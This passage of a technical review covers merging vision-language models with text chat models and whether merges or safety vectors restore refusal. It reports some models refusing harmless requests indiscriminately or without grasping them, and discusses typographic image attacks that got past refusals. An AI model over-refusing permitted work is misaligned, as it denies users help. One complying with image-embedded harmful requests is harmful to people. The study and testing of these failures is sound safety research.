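| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, VizWiz | 60.0% | 51.3% | 63.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, MME perception | 1,498 | 1,511 | 1,490 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna, MMBench | 67.4% | 63.0% | 64.3% |
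| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna, GQA | 64.2% | 61.2% | 62.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna, VizWiz | 57.6% | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna, MME perception | 1,519 | 1,481 | 1,500 |

On MMBench and GQA, merging mostly brought the Mistral version back to the scores its developers had reported for the unmerged model. Where the starting score was already close to the developers' figure, as with the Vicuna version on MMBench, merging added only about one point. LLaVA-1.5 shows the same pattern across the two benchmarks. Its MMBench score started low, at 50.2%, and rose to 62.6% at λ = 0.05, while its GQA score started at a normal 61.9% and fell to 59.5%.

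A likely reason is the format of the answers. MMBench requires the letter of an option, and GQA requires a word or a short phrase, so a model that describes the right answer in a sentence can get no credit. Merging could fix that by adding a little of the chat model's skill at following instructions, without improving the use of images. This is an inference, since Ratzlaff and colleagues did not report how many answers failed because of their format, and a mismatch in the prompt or the scoring could also have produced the low scores. But the unmerged model's normal score on MME fits this explanation, because MME requires only a yes or a no, which leaves less room for formatting errors. LLaVA (2024) also published MME results for this model from the same testing software that Ratzlaff and colleagues used, and the perception score was 1,501, within 11 points of theirs, so the software was not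 lowering scores on every benchmark.

Later work makes it more plausible that a merge can transfer instruction-following to image questions. In *Investigating Cross-Modal Skill Injection*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) merged several vision-language models with text models that had special skills. Adding Qwen2-Instruct to Qwen2-VL raised its score on MIA-Bench, a test of following detailed instructions about images, from 33.0 to 76.1. Adding Mistral-7B-Instruct to the base version of Idefics2, which had not been trained to follow instructions, raised its score from 9.8 to 75.9. The developers' own instruction-tuned version of Idefics2 scored lower, at 56.4.

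Merges with mathematical text models helped much less. Xu and colleagues found that they often slightly raised scores on the mathematical questions in MathVista, a test of reasoning about figures, but lowered scores on questions that depended more on reading the image. More than 40% of the mathematical merges failed to beat the original vision-language model. If merging mainly strengthened reasoning, as Ratzlaff and colleagues suggest, mathematics should have been one of the easier skills to improve.

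The gains on VizWiz are harder to explain. The merged LLaVA-1.6-Mistral scored about four points above its developers' result, and the merged Vicuna version scored nearly two points above. Some VizWiz photographs are too blurred or badly framed to answer the question, and the test gives credit for responding that it can't be answered. The chat model's weights may have made the merged models more likely to respond this way, but nobody has checked.

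### How much of the collapse is real?

The same suspicion applies to the scores at the other end of the table. GQA contains many yes-or-no questions, so a model that ignored the image and always answered "yes" would get a fair number right. Poor visual ability alone therefore can't explain a score of 0.0%. The merged model must have been answering in a form the test doesn't accept, probably full sentences like those Mistral writes in chat. The VizWiz score of 0.7% probably has the same cause.

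MME gives a better idea of the real loss. Each image comes with two questions, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. A task's score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both answers correct. Random guessing averages 50 + 25 = 75 points per task, or 750 over the ten perception tasks. The unmerged LLaVA-1.6-Mistral scored 761 points above chance. The merged model kept 740 of those points at λ = 0.05, 671 at λ = 0.1, 330 at λ = 0.5 and 208 at λ = 0.95.

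By this measure, the model lost about 12% of its visual perception at an anchor share of 0.1 and about 57% at 0.5. The loss at 0.5 is severe, but smaller than the nearly total loss GQA suggests. The two Vicuna-based models lost about 7% at λ = 0.1. These percentages are rough because a model that writes something other than yes or no scores below the guessing floor. The four cognition tasks in MME are less useful here because guessing earns 300 points on them, and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral scored only 316 before any merge.

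MMBench could mislead a developer in the opposite direction. At λ = 0.5 the merged model scored 46.3%, which is 22 points below the 68.7% reported by the model's developers but above the 40.6% the study measured for the unmerged model. Anyone who compared only the study's two scores would conclude that the merge was harmless. A study of merging should therefore check that its unmerged model performs about as well as published results before crediting the merge with any improvement.

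### Aya Vision's much larger anchor share

Two published models use an anchor share that would have severely impaired LLaVA-1.6-Mistral. In *Aya Vision*, Dash, Nan and colleagues (2025) built vision-language models with 8 and 32 billion parameters that work in 23 languages. They merged each with the text-only chat model it started from, which was a version of Cohere's Command R7B with further multilingual chat training for the smaller model and Aya Expanse 32B for the larger. They used plain interpolation across the whole backbone and trimmed nothing.

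The paper gives the merge setting as 0.4, which is the fraction taken from the vision-language model. The anchor share, the fraction taken from the text model, was therefore 0.6. The researchers chose this value after testing anchor shares from 0 to 0.7 on the 8B model, then used it for the 32B model too.

The main measure was a win rate against Pangea-7B, another multilingual vision-language model. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a separate AI model judged the tested model's answer better than Pangea-7B's answer to the same request. On image questions, merging raised the 8B model's win rate from 58.1% to 70.0%. As the anchor share rose above 0.4, text win rates kept climbing while image win rates levelled off. Average accuracy on two image tests with fixed answers, CVQA and xMMMU, also rose slightly.

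Merging did not fully restore text performance, as the merged Aya Vision 8B model was 5.9% behind the text model it started from in direct comparisons on open-ended text requests. The equivalent gap was larger for other vision-language models, at 44.1% for Molmo-7B, 22.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 16.4% for Pangea-7B. Those three differ from Aya Vision in many ways besides merging, so the comparison doesn't show that merging caused Aya Vision's smaller gap.

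Dash and colleagues also tried the usual alternative, mixing text-only examples into the visual training. With 30% text data and no merge, the text win rate rose from 50.2% to 75.8%, but the image win rate was only 54.4%. In another experiment, a fully fine-tuned model merged at λ = 0.5 did nearly as well on text, with a win rate of 72.8%, and far better on images, with 67.2%.

None of the 13 benchmarks in their evaluation measures refusal or any other aspect of safety. This is unfortunate, because a merge with an anchor share of 0.6 might restore refusal. Their training data may also have been especially likely to weaken it. They had an AI model rewrite the answers in existing image datasets, then searched the results for common failures, including refusals by the rewriting model. They regenerated those answers and discarded any that still failed. This is sensible when the questions are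 harmless, but as a result much of the visual training consisted of questions followed by compliant answers.

### Why Aya Vision tolerated it

Dash and colleagues argue that the merge worked because the vision-language model began as a copy of the text model, so the two share part of their training path. This helps explain why their weights can be averaged, but not why the result differed from that for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, which also began as a copy of the model that Ratzlaff and colleagues merged it with.

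Merged models did about equally well on images whether they were trained with LoRA or fully fine-tuned, although LoRA's small, constrained changes ought to be easier to merge. Dash and colleagues merged both versions at λ = 0.5 and found image win rates of 68.4% for LoRA and 67.2% for full fine-tuning, a difference within the noise. The LoRA version did better on text by 3.4 points. A fully fine-tuned model can evidently tolerate a large anchor share.

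Scoring probably accounts for some of the gap. A judge that compares whole answers doesn't penalize full sentences and may well favor the chat model's fluent style, which earns no credit on GQA. If Ratzlaff and colleagues had used a judge, their curve might have fallen much later. But Aya Vision's scores also held up on fixed-answer tests, and LLaVA's MME score fell by more than its answer format can easily explain, so Aya Vision probably did keep more of its visual ability than LLaVA.

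The training data may explain this. The rewriting lengthened the average answer in Dash and colleagues' image data from 14 words to 100 and made it more conversational. A model trained on such answers doesn't have to change its writing style as much, so more of what it learns may concern images, and partly restoring the chat model's style would do less damage. Aya Vision also trained on far more visual data, about 10 million examples compared with 760,000 for LLaVA-1.6. If that moved the weights further, the 40% of the change that survived the merge could still be larger than the entire change in LLaVA-1.6. Neither explanation has been tested directly. That would require training two models that differ only in their data and merging both at the same strengths.

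### Merging only the attention weights

Results from newer models suggest that some of them lose almost nothing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PlaM*, merged five vision-language models with text models, but changed only the attention weights, which control how much each word or image patch draws on the others. Their own method does this in the later layers only. For comparison they also merged the attention weights in every layer, with these results:

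| Vision-language model | Text model | MMBench before | MMBench after | GQA before | GQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaMA 7B | 64.0% | 56.1% | 61.9% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 77.2% | 78.4% | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 83.1% | 83.2% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-4B | 83.2% | 83.7% | 62.4% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 84.7% | 61.5% | 61.6% |

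LLaVA-1.5 started from a normal MMBench score this time, and the merge lowered that score by eight points and its score on the Chinese version of the test by 14. The drop supports the view that the gain Ratzlaff and colleagues saw for this model came from its low starting score. However, Wang and colleagues list LLaMA 7B as the text model for LLaVA-1.5, which was trained from Vicuna. If they did merge it with LLaMA, they moved its weights towards those of a model with no chat training, which may explain some of the drop.

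The Qwen models' scores hardly changed, but this is good news for restoring refusal only if the merges were strong. Wang and colleagues multiplied the two models' weights by separate numbers, which did not have to add up to one, and searched for the best combination in steps of 0.1. Unless they say otherwise, they report the best setting for each model and test. Such a search will choose a small contribution from the text model whenever a larger one lowers the score, so a flat score may only mean that the merge was weak. The merges also left the feed-forward layers unchanged, and these hold most of a typical backbone's weights. Wang and colleagues did not measure refusal before or after merging.

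### Smaller models

A small model might lose more visual ability in a merge, since it has fewer spare weights. Cohere Labs' 2026 project *Tiny Aya Vision* is set to test this. It adds vision to Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter text model that covers more than 70 languages, by training a projector and a LoRA adapter. The plan is to interpolate the result with the original Tiny Aya at anchor shares from 0.3 to 0.7 and check whether Aya Vision's 0.6 is still the best choice.

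The project's published results come from before any merge, and Cohere Labs calls merging untested at this scale. On CVQA, which asks multiple-choice questions about images from many cultures, the text model scored 25.6% without the images, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After training on English image data, the model scored 45.5%. A test without images is still a useful precaution. Ratzlaff and colleagues did not run one, so it is unclear how much of the 37.1% on MMBench at λ = 0.95 came from the images and how much from the wording of the questions.

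*Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) uses the smallest models in this literature. It was part of a competition to train models on about as many words as a child hears. The researchers trained a text model and a vision-language model, each with six layers, on a dataset of 100 million words. They trained the two separately from the same random weights, so neither was built from the other.

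The text model was merged into the vision-language model at anchor shares of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and the results were tested on BLiMP, which checks whether a model gives grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. The best text model scored 74.8% and the best vision-language model 73.8%, so there was little lost grammatical ability to restore. Merging clearly helped when the vision-language model was early in its training. Later, when its grammar scores began to fall, an anchor share of 0.3 helped maintain them.

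At that same share, scores on Winoground did not drop significantly. In Winoground, a model must choose which of two captions matches an image. The captions use the same words in a different order, such as "painting the white wall red" and "painting the red wall white". Guessing gives 50%, and earlier models in the competition scored between 51.6% and 56.2%, so a merged model had very little visual ability to lose. These models also had no chat or safety training, so the experiment could not have measured refusal.

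### The cost of choosing λ

Merging itself is cheap, but a developer who can't borrow an anchor share from another model has to find one by testing. For DARE, Xu and colleagues tried all 100 combinations of five weights for the vision-language model, five for the text model and four drop rates. Merging and testing them took 19 to 46 hours on a single A800 processor, depending on the benchmark, and cost $1,644 to $8,044, including the fees for AI judges.

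Plain interpolation has only one number to choose, so six to ten merges would cover a useful range. Most of them would best fall between 0.1 and 0.5, where Ratzlaff and colleagues tested no values. Each merge would need refusal tests on text and on images as well as tests of visual ability, because the anchor share that gives the best visual scores may be too small to restore any refusals.

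## How much refusal do interpolation and safety vectors restore?

The most direct evidence comes from two medical vision-language models. Interpolating them with a safer model restored some refusal of typed requests, but in one of the two it barely increased refusal of requests written inside images. Safety vectors brought refusal close to 100% for both kinds of request, but sometimes greatly reduced medical accuracy. Nobody checked whether the models had also started refusing harmless requests. Both methods come from work on text models, where the early results looked better.

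### Interpolation in text models

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tested plain interpolation on three text models in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. They fine-tuned each model on harmless data for reasoning, medical advice, programming or using software tools, then averaged each result with the original chat model. The table shows attack success on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests in 11 categories, in the six cases where fine-tuning raised it by more than three percentage points.

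| Text model | Fine-tuning task | Chat model | Fine-tuned | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Medical advice | 1.2% | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Reasoning | 1.2% | 12.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Programming | 1.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reasoning | 9.1% | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Medical advice | 9.1% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B-It | Programming | 0.0% | 5.8% | 3.0% |

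Interpolation reversed between 39% and 92% of the increase. The merged models did about as well on their tasks as the fine-tuned ones, and sometimes slightly better.

Farn and colleagues tried anchor shares from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept whichever gave the best task score on validation data, without considering safety. This still restored refusal, but choosing the share this way is risky. They also tried SLERP, which moves between two models along a curve instead of a straight line. For models this close together, SLERP should give almost the same weights as plain averaging, yet on the medical version of Llama-3, attack success was 24.3% with SLERP and 4.1% with plain averaging. The most likely reason is that choosing by task score led to a different anchor share for each method.

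These tests used plain harmful requests and no jailbreaks. They also did not cover over-refusal.

### Safety vectors in text models

Bhardwaj and colleagues added their safety vector to fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-Chat 7B, a text model, and the average rate of harmful answers fell from 17.86% to 4.57%. On CatQA, their own question set, the rate fell from 33.6% to 12.2% for models fine-tuned with LoRA and from 22.2% to 4.3% for fully fine-tuned models. The original chat model's rate was 2.2%.

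Those CatQA figures include the optional DARE step. DARE without the safety vector barely helped, leaving the two averages at 31.5% and 22.0%.

The repair was less complete in Vietnamese than in English. After it, the LoRA models trained on Chinese and English instructions gave harmful answers to about 14% of CatQA's questions in English and 27% of the same questions in Vietnamese. Llama-2-Chat already had a smaller gap before any fine-tuning, with 2.2% in English and 10.2% in Vietnamese.

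Performance on the models' tasks fell only slightly, by an average of 2.4% for the LoRA models and 0.5% for the fully fine-tuned ones. Not every newer model showed the same result. *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two more recent text models to sort news articles or Yahoo Answers questions by topic, then applied the same method to them. AdvBench is another set of harmful requests.

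| Text model | Task | Task accuracy before repair | After | AdvBench refusal before repair | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | News | 91% | 92% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yahoo Answers | 68% | 63% | 20% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | News | 86% | 69% | 4% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yahoo Answers | 63% | 25% | 4% | 33% |

The safety vector worked well on Qwen2.5, but on Llama-3.1 it restored at most half of the refusals and seriously reduced task performance. Zhou and colleagues argue that training a copy of the model on 500 harmful questions and answers changes its general abilities as well as its refusals, and that the subtraction used to compute the vector captures both changes. They filtered the vector to keep only the directions that mattered most when the chat model was refusing harmful requests. With the filtered vector, Llama-3.1 refused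 100% of AdvBench requests on both tasks, with task accuracies of 85% and 64%.

### A direct comparison on two medical models

Zhao and colleagues, in *The Forgotten Shield*, compared both methods on two medical vision-language models of about 7 billion parameters, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. To repair the models, they used plain merging as in Farn and colleagues, the unmodified safety vector (RESTA), and a tuned safety vector of their own. Lingshu's parent, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is itself a vision-language model, so the Lingshu results do not show what merging with a text-only chat model would do.

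They presented harmful requests as typed text, as typographic attacks in the style of FigStep, and in two other image formats that combine a related picture with a written phrase. AI judges graded the answers. They measured medical ability with eight tests, and only VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology scans, includes images. The first six rows of these results for Lingshu are safety scores, and the last three are accuracies. MedSafetyBench contains requests that breach medical ethics, and MedQA-MCMLE is a Chinese medical licensing exam.

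| Test of Lingshu-7B | Unrepaired | Plain merging | RESTA | Tuned safety vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, typed | 0.475 | 0.610 | 0.998 | 0.905 |
| HarmBench, typographic | 0.238 | 0.258 | 1.000 | 0.968 |
| CatQA, typed | 0.700 | 0.915 | 0.995 | 0.940 |
| CatQA, typographic | 0.213 | 0.220 | 0.998 | 0.935 |
| MedSafetyBench, typed | 0.602 | 0.720 | 1.000 | 0.880 |
| MedSafetyBench, typographic | 0.347 | 0.322 | 0.998 | 0.789 |
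| MedQA-MCMLE | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.321 | 0.746 |
| VQA-RAD | 0.674 | 0.625 | 0.614 | 0.663 |
| Average of all eight medical tests | 0.616 | 0.591 | 0.480 | 0.606 |

(The table leaves out HEx-PHI because some of its typographic scores look wrong. The typed scores fit a set of 300 questions, but typographic scores such as 0.2164 and 0.9982 do not. They do fit the 550 questions in CatQA.)

Plain merging raised the three safety scores for typed requests by an average of 16 percentage points and the three for typographic requests by an average of 0.1. On HarmBench, which had 400 requests judging from the scores, the merged model gave safe answers to 54 more typed requests than the unmerged model, but only eight more typographic ones. Scores for the other two image formats rose by about one point on average.

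A larger anchor share might have done better, and Zhao and colleagues do not report the share they used. But interpolation is unlikely to restore much refusal of image-based requests that the anchor never had. An anchor share of 1 would turn Lingshu back into Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which refused only 49.8% of the MM-SafetyBench requests that Zhang and colleagues divided between text and image.

Plain merging also lowered accuracy more on other medical tests than on the exam in the table. Accuracy fell by five points on VQA-RAD and by eight and ten points on two versions of Medbullets, a set of clinical questions.

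RESTA made Lingshu refuse almost all harmful requests in every format, but accuracy on MedQA-MCMLE fell from 0.751 to 0.321. The next-largest loss was on CMExam, another Chinese exam, where accuracy fell from 0.672 to 0.483, while accuracy on the American licensing exam fell only five points. The vector may have damaged the model's Chinese more than its medical knowledge, which could happen if the harmful examples used to build it were in English. Zhao and colleagues do not report the language of those examples or the strength of the vector. A weaker vector might have kept most of the safety with a smaller loss of accuracy.

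The results for HuatuoGPT-Vision differ in some ways:

| Test of HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Unrepaired | Plain merging | RESTA | Tuned safety vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, typed | 0.295 | 0.388 | 0.858 | 0.895 |
| HarmBench, typographic | 0.203 | 0.314 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| MedSafetyBench, typed | 0.480 | 0.529 | 0.949 | 0.980 |
| MedSafetyBench, typographic | 0.393 | 0.458 | 0.989 | 0.998 |
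| MedQA-MCMLE | 0.735 | 0.840 | 0.613 | 0.704 |
| VQA-RAD | 0.652 | 0.557 | 0.639 | 0.628 |
| Average of all eight medical tests | 0.547 | 0.572 | 0.488 | 0.534 |

Plain merging helped only slightly here, and about equally for typographic and typed requests. The merged model still gave harmful answers to more than 60% of HarmBench requests in each format. Merging brought no average improvement in the other two image formats.

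Zhao and colleagues report a larger gain that probably isn't real, a rise in the typed CatQA score from 0 to 0.593 after merging. A starting score of exactly 0 is hard to believe for a model that scored 0.124 on the typographic version of the same questions and 0.523 on the typed requests in HEx-PHI.

### Tuning the safety vector

Zhao and colleagues' own method removes the part of the safety vector that runs parallel to the medical task vector, then uses CMA-ES to search for the best strength for each vector. For the Lingshu results above, they used one strength α for the safety vector and one strength β for the medical vector throughout the model. The search tries to maximise a reward:

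R = w₁ · (medical accuracy) + w₂ · (safety score)

The two weights w₁ and w₂ set how much accuracy the developer will give up for safety.

For Lingshu, the result was a safety score of 0.905 on typed HarmBench requests and 0.968 on typographic ones, and an accuracy of 0.746 on MedQA-MCMLE. Average medical accuracy fell by one point, compared with nearly 14 points for RESTA.

It is less clear which step produced the improvement. The search could adjust the tuned vector to both safety and medical questions, but Zhao and colleagues describe no similar tuning for the RESTA baseline. They also did not run the search on a safety vector that still had its parallel part, so RESTA might have performed nearly as well with a well-chosen strength.

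To see what happens without the search, they tested three random pairs of α and β from its first round. Accuracy on MedQA-MCMLE averaged 0.440, with a standard deviation of 0.274, and the typed HarmBench score averaged 0.631, with a standard deviation of 0.308. All three models used the safety vector without its parallel part, so removing the overlap was not enough to protect medical ability. Some of the loss may have come from a poorly chosen β, since the random pairs also varied the strength of the medical vector.

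The random models' average safety score was higher than the tuned model's on five of the 15 tests, including both the typed and typographic versions of MedSafetyBench. These averages come from only three models and are very rough, but they suggest that the search mattered more for keeping medical accuracy than for restoring refusal.

Zhao and colleagues also tried using a separate α and β for each layer. This raised Lingshu's safety scores to at least 0.98 on 14 of the 15 tests, but VQA-RAD accuracy fell to 0.581, from 0.663 with a single α and β and 0.674 before any repair. The average over all eight medical tests, 0.592, hides most of this loss because the other seven tests contain no images. Zhao and colleagues prefer the layer-by-layer version for high-stakes medical use. In a model meant to read scans, the safety gain doesn't seem to justify losing nine points on the only visual test,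 at least until someone has tried a reward that gives images more weight.

### Did the repaired models refuse harmless requests too?

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how often the models refuse harmless requests, so some of the scores near 1.0 may reflect indiscriminate refusal.

The tuned Lingshu answered the medical exams almost as accurately as the unrepaired model, so it can't have refused many exam questions. But few exam questions resemble a harmful request. A medical model ought to handle much harder cases too, such as a nurse asking what dose of a painkiller is fatal.

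The typographic scores are also suspiciously good. Before the repair, both models were less safe on typographic HarmBench requests than on typed ones, but afterwards they were safer on the typographic ones. HuatuoGPT-Vision with RESTA scored 0.858 on typed requests and 0.990 on typographic ones, although typed requests are easier to read. FigStep requests always come with much the same typed prompt, which asks the model to fill in a numbered list shown in the image. A model could therefore score 1.0 by refusing every request in that format. Testing it on harmless lists in the same format, such as the steps for baking bread, would show whether it does.

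One of the study's examples suggests that a repaired model can refuse without understanding the request. The model was asked to invent a medical history that would justify an unnecessary knee replacement, but it instead declined to write letters excusing someone from physical education. The judge would still count that as a safe answer.

Results on CARES, a set of medical prompts, may be another sign of over-refusal. CARES grades prompts from 0 to 3 for harmfulness, and its designers wanted it to detect over-refusal as well as unsafe answers. It is the only safety test on which no method came close to 1.0. RESTA scored 0.744 on Lingshu and 0.785 on HuatuoGPT-Vision, and the tuned vector scored 0.735 and 0.783. If the scoring penalised refusals of the harmless prompts, a model that refused nearly everything could not score much higher than this. This is a guess, because Zhao and colleagues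 define the safety score only as one minus the attack success rate.

A small experiment on text models shows how much over-refusal merging can cause. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, one to refuse jailbreaks and the other to grade the harmfulness of CARES prompts on the four-point scale. They then merged the copies with equal weights.

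| Text model | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered | Harm graded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma-3-1B-IT | 28.7% | 92.9% | 0.3% |
| Copy trained to refuse | 88.0% | 73.8% | 0.8% |
| Copy trained to grade harm | 0.8% | 100.0% | 77.0% |
| Plain average of the two copies | 81.1% | 81.0% | 12.7% |
| DARE combined with TIES | 85.3% | 72.9% | 0.8% |

The plain average kept most of the refusal, even though its weights were only halfway to those of the refusing copy. It also refused 19.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 7.1% for the original model. The combination of DARE and TIES refused the most jailbreaks of any merge, so it would rank best on attack success alone, but it also refused the most harmless prompts, at 27.1%.

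The merged models also lost most or all of their ability to judge how harmful a prompt was. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this largely to the size of the changes, which were four to five times as large in each layer of the refusing copy as in the grading copy. When they weakened the refusal vector by training the refusing copy on far fewer examples, the plain average refused far fewer jailbreaks (58.8%) and answered barely more harmless prompts (81.9%). Harm grading stayed at 10.5%, so the size of the changes can't be the whole explanation.

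A high refusal rate may also overstate how safe a model is against a determined attacker. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), a benchmark of merged text models, reports that refusal of fixed prompts does not predict resistance to attacks that adapt to the model.

### HuatuoGPT-Vision's uncertain anchor

Lingshu's anchor can already process images. Zhao and colleagues do not name the anchor they used for HuatuoGPT-Vision. If it cannot process images, HuatuoGPT-Vision's results are much more relevant than Lingshu's to merging with a text chat model.

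HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B exists in two versions. FreedomIntelligence trained one version from the text model Qwen2-7B using the LLaVA-1.5 architecture, according to its description of the release, *HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B*. The paper that Zhao and colleagues cite, *HuatuoGPT-Vision, Towards Injecting Medical Visual Knowledge into Multimodal LLMs at Scale* (2024), describes the same architecture with two other text models, Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B. The other version is built on Qwen2.5-VL, but its description, *HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (Qwen2.5-VL Architecture)*, still includes the sentence about Qwen2-7B, so the two are easy to confuse.

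The medical scores point weakly towards the text model. Plain merging raised HuatuoGPT-Vision's accuracy on two text exams, MedQA-MCMLE by 10 points and CMExam by nearly 10, but lowered its accuracy on VQA-RAD, which tests image questions, by almost 10. One would expect this pattern from moving the weights towards a model that was never trained on images. When Lingshu was repaired with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the anchor, its scores on the same two exams rose by less than two points each. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Lingshu had different medical training, though, so this comparison can't settle the matter.

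If the anchor was Qwen2-7B, a safety vector from a text-only model would have raised the typographic score from 0.203 to 0.990, even though that model had never been trained to refuse anything in an image. Plain merging with a text-only model would also have restored only about nine points of refusal of typed HarmBench prompts. Neither conclusion is safe without knowing which model was the anchor. The name "Qwen2-7B" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the pretrained model or the chat version, and only the chat version has had safety training.

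### The closest test with a text chat model

No published study appears to have merged one vision-language model with only its own text chat model and then measured refusal. Zhu and colleagues came closest by merging Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a text chat model, with two or three of the vision-language models built from it. They measured attack success on HarmBench's text requests but did not test harmful images.

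| Models merged | Anchor share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-Video | 0 | 19.4% |
| The same two and the chat model | 0.33 | 18.2% |
| Qwen2-VL, LLaVA-Video and LLaVA-OneVision | 0 | 23.7% |
| The same three and the chat model | 0.25 | 20.4% |
| The same three and the chat model, weighted | Set by hand, value not reported | 15.4% |
| The chat model alone | 1 | 15.9% |

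Adding the chat model to an equal average lowered attack success by 1.2 points in one case and 3.3 in the other. On a test of 200 requests, those are differences of about two and seven requests, and either could be due to chance. Averaging the three vision-language models without the chat model helped about as much, lowering attack success from 27.2%, the average of their individual rates, to 23.7%. Qwen2-VL had a lower rate than the chat model, at 11.4%, so it probably helped restore refusal, as the chat model was meant to.

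The weighted merge did better, matching the chat model's own refusal. Its formula is:

θ = α₀ θ_chat + (1 − α₀)(α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + α₃θ₃)

Here α₀ is the anchor share, and the other three weights are larger for vision-language models that have moved further from the chat model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this distance is a useful guide to which weights matter.

The improvement from 20.4% to 15.4% may have a simpler explanation. They convert the distances into merging weights with a softmax function, whose output depends on the differences between its inputs. The average changes to a model's weights are tiny, so those differences are too, and the merging weights come out nearly equal. Inputs of 0.010 and 0.001, for example, give merging weights that differ by less than 1%. If they applied softmax to the raw distances, as their description suggests, the weighted merge was almost an equal average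 of the three vision-language models, combined with a hand-picked anchor share. An anchor share above 0.25 could then account for the improvement.

The weighted merge was slightly worse than Qwen2-VL alone at visual tasks. On MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, it scored 48.1%, compared with 49.4% for Qwen2-VL. On Video-MME, which tests video understanding, it scored 61.0%, compared with 62.8%. The equal average of all four models scored slightly higher than the weighted merge on MMMU, at 48.8%, but lower on Video-MME, at 56.9%.

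This is the best available sign that a text chat model can help restore refusal of typed requests without ruining visual ability, but it is hard to apply to an ordinary repair. The merged model was slightly less safe than Qwen2-VL. Its attack success rate was 15.4%, down from 34.1% for LLaVA-OneVision, but the merge also included two other vision-language models, one of which was already safer than the chat model.

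## Is a safety-tuned vision-language model a better merging partner than the text model?

The original chat model never learned to refuse requests made through images, so merging with it can restore image refusals only if its text refusals carry over to images. Developers could instead merge with a vision-language model that has had safety training on images. Lee and colleagues tried this with two models from the Llama 2 family, and attack success fell to about 1% or less on both text and image requests. Visual accuracy held up well in one merged model but badly in the other. Nobody appears to have merged the same vision-language model with both kinds of partner, so any comparison is indirect.

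### Two partners with the same parent

Lee and colleagues started from LLaMA-2-Chat-VL, the vision-language model they had adapted from Llama-2-Chat 7B. They fine-tuned two copies of it:

- The safety-tuned copy trained on VLGuard, the set of safety examples with images.
- The conversation-tuned copy trained on WildVision-Chat-46k, a set of chats about images.

They then averaged the weights of the two copies with an anchor share of 0.4, meaning the safety-tuned copy counted for 40% of the average. The merge did not use the text-only Llama-2-Chat.

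Because both copies have the same parent, the average can be rewritten. If τ_safe and τ_conv are the changes that each round of fine-tuning made to the parent's weights, then:

θ = 0.4 (θ_VLM + τ_safe) + 0.6 (θ_VLM + τ_conv) = θ_VLM + 0.4 τ_safe + 0.6 τ_conv

A safety-tuned copy of the vision-language model has a clear advantage in principle, because merging with it keeps the model's visual training at full strength, while merging with the text chat model weakens it. The changes from safety tuning can still interfere with visual ability.

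The merged model gave harmful answers to 0.31% of text requests and 0.72% of image requests, and its average accuracy on three visual tests was 61.6%. On text it was much safer than Llama-2-Chat, whose attack success rate was 10.4%, so restoring the entire original backbone would have left the model less safe on typed requests than this merge did. The VLGuard training must have added refusals that the original chat model lacked.

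It is unclear whether the conversation-tuned partner was necessary. On its own, it was about as accurate as its parent (64.4% versus 64.3%) and only slightly safer, with an average attack success rate of 71.1% versus 75.3%. When Lee and colleagues gave both tuned copies harmful text requests, the safety-tuned copy's internal states diverged from the parent's in the upper layers, where similarity fell to nearly 0.7, while the conversation-tuned copy's states stayed about equally close to the parent's throughout the network. Averaging the safety-tuned copy with its parent would be an obvious control and would save a round of fine-tuning, but the paper reports no such merge.

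### Comparison with ordinary safety training

The same paper includes three ways of using image safety data without merging. Mixed training adds VLGuard to the visual instruction data. Sequential training applies VLGuard afterwards, and it produced the safety-tuned copy used in the merge. The third method is preference training on SPA-VL, a dataset of preferred and rejected answers to questions about images, which the researchers applied to Tulu-2-VL. All the models in this table are vision-language models:

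| Model | Text attack success | Image attack success | Harmless questions refused | Visual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat-VL, no safety training | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-VL, mixed training | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-VL, sequential training | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-VL, merged | 0.3% | 0.7% | Not reported | 61.6% |
| Tulu-2-VL, no safety training | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% | 65.3% |
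| Tulu-2-VL, preference training | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 61.3% |

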